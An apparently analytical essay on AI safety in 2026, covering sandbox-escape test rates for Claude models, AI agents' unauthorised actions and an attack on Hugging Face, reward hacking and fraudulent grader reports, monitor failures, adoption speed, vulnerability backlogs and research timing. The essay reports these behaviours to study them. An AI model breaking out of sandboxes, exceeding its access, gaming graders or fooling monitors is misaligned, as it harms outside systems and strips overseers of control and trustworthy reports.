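The best evidence that problems get fixed comes from Anthropic's tests of its newer models. The company puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and counts how often the model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, so the improvement isn't confined to one model.

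The sandbox is deliberately weak, so the test measures whether a model will exploit a weakness, not whether it could escape a strong sandbox. Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model, so lost ability is unlikely to explain the thirteenfold fall on the same test. The fall is good evidence that the model is less inclined to exploit weaknesses it finds.

The percentages are much less informative, because they depend on the scenario. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, twice its rate in the weakened sandbox. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which came between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, did so about 30% of the time. If a change of scenario can double a model's rate of bad behaviour, then 3.1% is not an estimate of how often it will behave badly in real use. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more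 often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

A low rate can also add up to many failures, because companies run such agents thousands of times. If a model had a 3.1% chance of overstepping on each of 100 independent occasions, it would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once.

A test also cannot find a failure that nobody has thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Anthropic has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

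In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the copied incident. The company explained that the incidents had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of how Anthropic sets its thresholds, tentatively agreed (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

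### Symptoms and causes

Most of the quick repairs were worth making, but they limited what a reckless model could reach without making it less reckless. OpenAI strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps. The company paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, moved the riskiest ones into stronger sandboxes, and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

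Monitoring can also miss problems. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the records of the incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week stress test.

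The most likely cause is training. If a model cheats and the scoring program doesn't detect it, the program rewards the cheating, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks this may explain the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini. In the hospital case, the grading program marked some of the agent's answers correct.

Anthropic tested whether rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much wider misbehaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks on which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The comparison shows that rewarded cheating can have this effect, but not that it caused the real incidents.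 Anthropic also looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one.

Anthropic had been working on this cause for months before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training for an earlier Mythos model after seeing signs of cheating. By spring its staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Even then, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty tasks in training. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred. Shah had asked whether developers would repair the cause of a problem or work around it. Anthropic did try to repair this one, but it had too few people to check all the tasks.

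OpenAI says that it has also improved its grading, but in its most recent case, from 6 October, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports. Critics have wanted the company to do more about causes. OpenAI once paused an internal deployment while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the pause but objected that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of a product. METR has asked companies to log every such incident and to investigate how training produced the motives behind the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

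### Did the warning shots work?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records in July, and Anthropic then shared what it found. OpenAI also set up an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

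The incidents slowed development much less than the months or years Christiano had expected in 2022. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training for several weeks, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some work on models. But Anthropic published its safety report on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, about a month after it disclosed the incidents, and Mythos 5.2 followed ten weeks later. Christiano was describing a warning about an AI that wants to seize power, so one could argue that these milder incidents justified a smaller response. Even so, the pauses were much shorter than the months it took to discover some of the failures.

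Governments have had a smaller part in the repairs so far. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found another case itself in August, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. The institute found no real-world harm from them. OpenAI says it is working with dozens of regulators on rules for disclosing incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. At the end of August, Anthropic was still asking for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to control its pace, which it said would need government and companies to coordinate.

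### Where the fixes came from

These repairs support the default view only if companies would have made them without targeted research. Sealing a test environment and blocking its network access are ordinary security work. A company whose software had broken into another firm would do both, whatever it thought about superintelligence. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in a campaign that began in April.

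Much of the work on cheating is also ordinary product work. A coding assistant that fakes its results is a bad product, and a task that a model can pass by cheating doesn't teach it the skill the company wants to sell. Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of cheating only late in training, and has been building tools to catch such behavior since then. Gleave predicted something close to this in 2019, when he said developers would have commercial reasons to solve such problems.

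*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method of the same kind. A model reads how users respond to ChatGPT's answers and looks for failures that nobody had thought to test for. But the method depends on a user noticing that something is wrong, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no user.

Other repairs relied on research into dangers that had not yet appeared in products. The experiment with 80 faulty tasks is an example of what safety researchers call a model organism, an AI they deliberately make misaligned in order to study it. Hubinger credits such work with showing the importance of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to think of itself as bad when it cheats. Anthropic also tries never to train on a model's chain of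 thought, in case the model learns to hide its reasoning. Customers would be unlikely to demand that rule, but without it the written reasoning that exposed so many of these incidents might have been much less useful.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% probably owes something to both kinds of work. Anthropic's best guess is that biased reasoning declined because of better training tasks in general and tasks written specially to teach aligned behaviour. It found that adding more of the special tasks reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training, so they seem to have had some effect of their own. Measuring how much each change contributed would require training the same model with each one alone, and Anthropic has published no such comparison for Mythos 5.2. We therefore can't tell from the fall how well a company would have done with ordinary product work alone. A company that first took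 up the subject in July could have sealed its sandboxes by the end of August, but it would probably have had no tested method for finding out what its training had done to the model inside them.

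## Will society and its institutions adapt in time?

A developer's mistakes do less harm if others adopt AI slowly enough to notice them. Hospitals, courts and banks take time to rebuild their work around a new model. The best-known argument that this delay will give society time to adapt is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

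"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI "normal" in the sense that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not mean minor, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The paper rejects the idea of an abrupt takeoff and considers superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

### Three stages, each with a speed limit

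Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or business decides to use a product. AI changes the economy only after all three, once its use has spread widely. Because each stage has its own speed limits, a laboratory can make rapid progress for years while most workplaces barely change.

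Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. The essay's example is a program that a large medical-records company sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. After that, a hospital will want much more evidence before it trusts the next program. Organisations also have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too.

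Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours because most of those people used it rarely. Use has grown since then, so the figures are out of date, but they still show that much of the population can try a technology long before it is used for much of their work.

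### Why slow adoption favours resilience

If AI's effects unfold over decades, people will see the first harms while few important systems depend on AI, and they can respond to what went wrong. They will also be bad at predicting later problems. Narayanan and Kapoor compare our position to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to predict computers. They conclude that the main defence against catastrophic risks should be resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures and misuse that nobody prevented.

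A fraudster can use a model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. When a customer asks a model to draft a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether the customer is a marketer or a fraudster. A mail filter can check the sender and the links, and it works whichever model wrote the message.

The strength of this argument depends on how well anyone can forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten possible problems each account for a tenth of the expected harm. Research that removes 90% of one problem cuts the total by 9%. A general resilience measure that makes every problem 20% less harmful cuts the total by 20%, so it is the better choice. But if researchers have good reason to think one problem accounts for half the expected harm, the same targeted research on that problem cuts the total by 45%. With these figures, targeted research is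 better whenever one problem accounts for more than about 22% of the expected harm. People who think misaligned AI is by far the largest danger will therefore reject the conclusion even if they accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption.

### The 2026 revision

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They place themselves between two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and they include some of the industry's strongest critics in it. The second wants to protect existing institutions from disruption.

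Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptics that trials cause the delay, but ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations.

The word "transformative" is a smaller change than it looks, because the 2025 essay already applied it to electricity and the internet. Its authors have changed their minds more about how much work adaptation will take. The essay stressed that keeping control of AI needed no drastic policy, but they now write that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and that institutions need serious reforms to go on serving their purpose. In 2025 they rejected a fast takeoff, so they saw no need to look beyond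 the world they described. But the first item on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to give people early warning of it. They treat alignment as one defence among several and call resilience the most neglected. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for safety research, also has a resilience pillar.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore no longer belong with those who expect things to go well by default. They want special effort, mostly on institutions rather than models. Their programme also contains a tension, because the slow stages give society time to adapt, but Kapoor and colleagues want to speed some of them up since delay also harms people. They object, for example, to people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Removing a delay leaves less time to notice mistakes, so the order of reforms matters.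 Speeding up a drug trial is safer if the system for spotting side effects improves first.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software security is a good test of this view, because AI has greatly sped up one step of the work and people keep records of the other steps. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws newly catalogued that year. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) compares this with 48,150 in all of 2025, a figure from a slightly different count. In *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, Loupia (2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI.

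Repairs have not kept up with the software flaws that AI helps find. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and lists many of them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a review of the ledger as of 2 November by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of these flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

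The 4% figure is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, or about 12% of the 5,087 reported. The ledger also leaves out what companies repair in their own software. Glasswing had verified a total of at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes a large clean-up of Anthropic's own systems. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells vulnerability data. But even by Anthropic's figures, most of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects remain unfixed.

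The delay comes largely from the time people need to check each report. By early October, Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws described in 80% of its 120 reports.

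So people do set the pace, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but here the slow pace is a problem. They argued that slow human work protects society by delaying the effects of AI. In this case the slow human work is the defence, and AI has sped up the discovery of things to defend against.

### Are attackers taking advantage?

So far attackers have used few of these flaws. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of all catalogued flaws, roughly the same share as before the surge, and have exploited only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

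Although the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed stable, their number has grown because the total is growing rapidly. VulnCheck had recorded 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November, about twice the roughly 670 that a 1.4% share would imply for 2025. Google, which counts far fewer cases, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The monthly rate was therefore about two-thirds higher in 2026. If AI were mostly finding obscure flaws that nobody would ever use, the exploited share should have fallen.

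Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. Other companies, which track different attacks, report much shorter times, as in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

Institutions have responded by changing their rules within months. Security researchers traditionally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027. The company says 90 days made sense when repairs happened at human speed and somebody else was unlikely to find the same flaw, but that neither condition still holds. In October the curl project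 began taking reports of minor flaws in public so that more people could help assess them. In June CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

However, new rules don't give anyone more time to fix flaws. Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers and that operators of critical infrastructure cannot always meet them. If a deadline passes without a fix, publishing the flaw alerts attackers as well as users. CISA's rule sets deadlines partly by whether a flaw is on the agency's list of those that attackers already use, and that list can lag. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical-records program that serves an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting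 five new flaws in the program within 24 hours of the flaws' entry in the public catalogue. Almost four weeks later, none of OpenEMR's flaws was on CISA's list.

### Thirteen years to start drafting

Arms control has moved far more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start work on rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets with little or no human control. They have until 2028 to draft a possible accord, and they did not decide whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

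ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Slow diplomacy explains only part of the delay. The talks took place under a weapons convention whose rules let any of the 128 countries that have ratified it block a decision, and governments that lead in AI weapons want to develop them without restrictions. More warning or better evidence would help diplomats who had not understood the problem, but would do little to change the minds of governments that understand it and expect to gain from the weapons.

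Counting this simply as a failed prediction would be unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis. Some of their reasoning may still apply to it. According to campaigners, armies have used drones that strike on their own in a few conflicts, but these weapons are not yet widespread, so governments may still have time to regulate them. In the security case, companies and agencies changed their own rules within months, without needing anyone else's consent. When adaptation requires rivals to agree, slow adoption may give them more time without making agreement more likely.

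### Users who can skip the slow stages

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has many critics. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. The main objection is that adopters differ in how cautious they are. A hospital adopts AI slowly because a bad program would harm its patients and its reputation, but this does not slow down an AI company that uses its own models, or a criminal.

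An AI company can use a new model as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers to trust it or reorganize their work around it. If the model then speeds up AI research, the invention stage accelerates before the public has adopted anything. A model can also do harm before its release. The attack on Hugging Face and several of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, so public caution about using AI could not have prevented them.

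Attackers have even less reason to wait, because they lose little if an attack fails, and the damage from a successful one falls on their victims. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study published security fixes. A fix shows where the flaw was, so hackers can attack systems whose owners have not yet installed it.

Ordinary businesses may also be less careful than the argument assumes. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. Five that it made public now have fixes, but many that it disclosed privately do not. A company soon finds out if an AI tool gives customers wrong answers, but it may not learn of a security flaw until someone has exploited it, so the potential harm does not slow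 adoption.

In Kapoor and colleagues' view, research has slow stages of its own, even inside an AI company. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and AI has improved rapidly on these. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work, where somebody has to decide what is worth studying and whether the findings mean anything. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

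This answer is reasonable, but it covers only part of the objection. The paper describes these as first results and says the tests will be repeated with newer models, so it treats the limit as something that could disappear. A company might also speed up its research a great deal by automating only the work with checkable results, such as making training code run faster, while people choose the questions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did not need to be good researchers to do so.

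The authors rely on resilience to protect society against attackers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and criminals can use a model that nobody has aligned. They therefore doubt that aligning a few companies' models or restricting access can make society safe. This is a strong case for better defences, but the backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that society is not building them fast enough without special effort.

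### Harms that leave time to recover

Resilience works by limiting how long a harm lasts. For a harm that people can repair, a rough formula is:

expected loss = chance of the harm × damage per day × days until recovery

Suppose a hospital network has a 10% chance of an attack that costs it $2 million a day for 20 days. Its expected loss is $4 million. Good backups that shorten the recovery to five days reduce the expected loss to $1 million, even if the network gets no better at predicting or preventing attacks. Faster recovery can at least partly reduce most of the harms in the security record, although restoring a clinic's computers does not make its patients' stolen records secret again.

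Recovery plans cannot help with irreversible harms, so the only option is to make those harms less likely. Human extinction is the clearest example. An AI takeover is another, because people could no longer correct the mistake. Some general defences still help, since an AI trying to seize power would find fewer ways into well-secured computers. But these defences must be in place beforehand, so building resilience against such harms is a form of advance preparation and carries the same risk of coming too late.

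Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the most likely future, such preparation may still be worthwhile. Their 2025 essay aims to describe the median outcome and puts no probabilities on the others. Someone could accept it as the best single forecast, give a 10% chance to AI escaping human control, and still want researchers to work on that possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic interventions against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. That is a serious objection to sweeping restrictions on who may build or use AI, but a much weaker one to alignment research, which mostly takes money and researchers' time.

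## Should the research be done now, later or by AI?

Researchers can start on a worthwhile problem at the wrong time. If they start too early, they know little about the systems they hope to make safe, but if they wait, those systems may arrive before they finish. They might also choose deferral, which means leaving the problem for later, more capable AI to solve.

### Hanson's case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson argued for waiting. An economist who expected AI to grow out of many small tools, he accepted that AI would one day be a big part of the world and deserve a lot of effort. But he thought people would understand the problem better later and money saved now would buy more work then, so anyone who wanted to start early had to show why AI was an exception.

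Hanson thought that solving AI's problems mostly requires a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear power station can analyse accidents that have never happened, but they need drawings to work out what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke. Thinking in general terms about which problems AI might cause takes far fewer people, and Hanson thought a hundred would probably be enough, perhaps even ten. He said a few people should always be asking whether more should join them yet, and suggested tracking progress on the hardest parts of AI to help them decide.

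He compared starting too early to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field of study, but it would have been useless for nine centuries. He also feared that years of false alarms would teach the public to ignore a real one.

Hanson accepted one exception, an abrupt takeoff. Suppose human-level AI could appear all at once in any year, with an average wait of 200 years. The chance that it appears next year would be half a percent, high enough that people should prepare immediately. If AI instead builds up from thousands of small advances, its arrival date varies much less, and people can see that it is still far away. Hanson thought that nearly all innovation comes in small steps and that human-level AI was at least a century off. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, attributed much of his disagreement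 with worried researchers to these long timelines.

The argument for saving money depends heavily on that forecast. At a real return of 3% a year, a fund grows about nineteenfold in a century but only 16% in five years, which is a small gain for going five years without research.

By Hanson's own test, the time for much of this work has come. Researchers now have concrete systems to study, and they can trace step by step how the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July failed. Waiting a century is also hard to reconcile with models that do weeks of programming in hours. His argument still has some force for systems that nobody has designed yet, since a safeguard for one of them may rest on wrong guesses about how it will work. Hanson returned to the subject in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), where he remarked that others in the debate had not engaged with him for years.

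### Ord's five considerations

Hanson gave different advice for different kinds of work, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), took this much further. He described five considerations, of which one favours waiting and four favour starting early:

- Nearsightedness is a reason to wait. The further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see it. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may learn that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI companies would have solved her problem anyway.
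- Course setting should come early. If a field is putting its effort into the wrong thing, each year of delay in correcting it wastes more work.
- Self-improvement should also come early, because a new skill or a better-run organisation pays off in every later year.
- Growth means using work now to obtain more work later, for instance by investing money or recruiting people. It compounds, so an early start is worth a lot. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work.
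- Serial depth is a reason to start early when each stage of a project must finish before the next can begin. However many builders you hire, they can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth. Ord was least certain about this consideration, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research needs to start.

He found it quite plausible that research on a specific problem in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that recruiting or changing direction could be worth ten times as much, though these were rough guesses. He acknowledged that some early research is useful because it shows whether a risk is real or persuades other scientists to take the subject seriously, but he counted those benefits as course setting and growth.

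In 2014 Ord relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, about 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away. These are somewhat different events, but the estimated time left has more than halved. By his reasoning, direct research should now get a larger share of the effort. He had expected career advice to shift this way, from recruiting to specialist technical work.

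### A year of training or a year of research

Suppose a safety researcher can spend next year either on direct research or on training someone else. Assume the following, with invented numbers:

- A year of direct research now produces one year's worth of useful results, whenever AI arrives.
- A year of training produces one new researcher, who needs two more years of practice before doing anything useful.
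- The new researcher then works until transformative AI arrives, but half of this work would have happened anyway, because some people find their own way into the field.

If AI arrives *T* years from now, and *T* is at least three, then

value of the training year = ½ × (*T* − 3)

Training is worth nothing if AI arrives in three years, as much as direct research if AI arrives in five, and five times as much if AI arrives in thirteen. Nearsightedness strengthens the case for training. If direct research now is worth only a tenth of a year's useful results, as Ord suggested in 2014, training is worth as much if AI arrives in a little over three years.

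If the researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will arrive in three years and a 20% chance that it will arrive in thirteen, training is worth 20% of 5, or 1, the same as direct research. So someone can be fairly sure that AI will come too soon for training to help and still have no reason to prefer direct research.

That result changes if research is worth more when AI comes early, which it might well be, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If a year of research is worth three times as much in the early case, its expected value rises to 80% of 3 plus 20% of 1, or 2.6, while training still gives 1. So two people who agree about when AI will come can still disagree about whether to choose research or training, if they differ on how much a little extra research would help when time is short.

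### Planning without a date

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are usually less precise than the single years people quote. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then and about a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own 80% range for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. He concludes that people should take the whole range seriously instead of betting on a short or a long wait.

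A long wait changes the problem as well as the time available. By 2035 other companies may lead the industry, AI may work differently, and different politicians will be in charge. Plans that depend on today's leading companies would lose much of their value if those companies fell behind.

Slow projects can still be worth starting. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have any influence keeps about 80% of its expected value. Christiano's estimate is much more discouraging, at a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. If that chance recurred every year, a five-year project would have only about a 13% chance of finishing in time. Even then, a project that would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the best quick one would be slightly better in expectation, unless quick work is worth more when AI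 comes early. Ord's examples of slow projects include AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a field ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. But this example is a selected success, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail.

In July, Ord gave Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours the example of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town should prepare for both. It needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would take too long to help in an early eruption but could save the buildings in a late one.

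The mix also makes better use of a limited budget, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve the most. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, and the risk of disaster is 20% in either case. The first 50 researchers who prepare for one of these cases cut its risk by eight percentage points, and the next 50 cut it by only one more. Work for one case does nothing for the other. With 100 researchers in total, the results are:

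| Plan | Cut in risk if AI comes early | Cut in risk if AI comes late | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prepare for early arrival | 9 points | 0 | 1.8 points |
| All prepare for late arrival | 0 | 9 points | 7.2 points |
| Half prepare for each | 8 points | 8 points | 8 points |

Splitting the researchers between the early and late cases is best, even though late arrival is four times as likely. If the team were smaller, or early arrival much less likely, it could be better to put everyone on the late case.

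Each researcher can specialise in preparing for AGI to arrive at a particular time. According to the interview summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord wants someone working on each plausible date but doesn't ask each person to cover them all. In his view, people who can do something useful this year should do it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, while people who work on AI's dangers may prepare too little for late arrival.

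### Codes for a computer that did not exist

Cryptography offers a good example of preparing for a danger before it arrives. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that are too hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly, though nobody had such a machine or knew when anyone would.

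In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked cryptographers around the world to propose replacements. They spent years attacking one another's designs. In 2022 researchers broke two of the remaining candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, using ordinary computers. The institute published its first three standards in August 2024, when no quantum computer could yet break the old codes.

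Waiting for that computer would have been a mistake, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them years later, and companies need a long time to replace the software in all their equipment. The late failures of Rainbow and SIKE also show that some research has to happen in sequence. Somebody had to propose a scheme before others could attack it, and some of the weaknesses took years to find, so a larger team working only in the last year might have missed them.

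This case disproves the claim that people can't usefully prepare for a technology that doesn't exist. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's narrower claim that they need something concrete to work on. Cryptographers knew from Shor's method what the future machine would be able to do, so they could study that attack on paper, and they could try other attacks on ordinary computers. Nobody has an equally exact description of how a superintelligent AI would deceive its developers.

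A single hand-picked success doesn't show how often early work succeeds, because efforts that prepared for the wrong danger get little attention. Estimating the success rate would require listing early efforts before knowing how they turned out, then counting the successes. Publishing a cryptographic standard also doesn't guarantee that it will last, since mathematicians may find new attacks on it.

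Ord also gives an example from arms control, where the difficulty was political as well as technical. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were cutting their nuclear bomber fleets. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side could see them from the air. Ord tells 80,000 Hours that people find such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time, and he complains that many who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day on it. The example shows that a problem that seems hopeless can have a simple answer, but not that every problem has one.

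### How much research can AI do?

Later AI might do most of the remaining research faster and more cheaply than people can. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how close that is by testing how well models choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and allows 40 hours on one powerful chip. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate AI writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the tested model then decides what to try next. All the models and the 24 human experts, at least two on each task, used the same AI to run their experiments, so the comparison depends little on programming skill.

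Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, which is roughly like matching a 40-hour result in 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably ahead, but by an uncertain margin. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

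The tasks suit AI in one important way, because every contestant gets a clear score that is quick to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models on four of the tasks, both became about half as efficient. With so few tasks this could be chance, and the human experts did not try this harder version. The contestants also didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving. The researchers found no really new component in 540 of the models' final entries, but they found none in the human entries either.

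Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and this weakness matters more for safety. The strongest human contestants first measured how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. A safety researcher who doesn't check for chance variation may announce a safeguard that does nothing.

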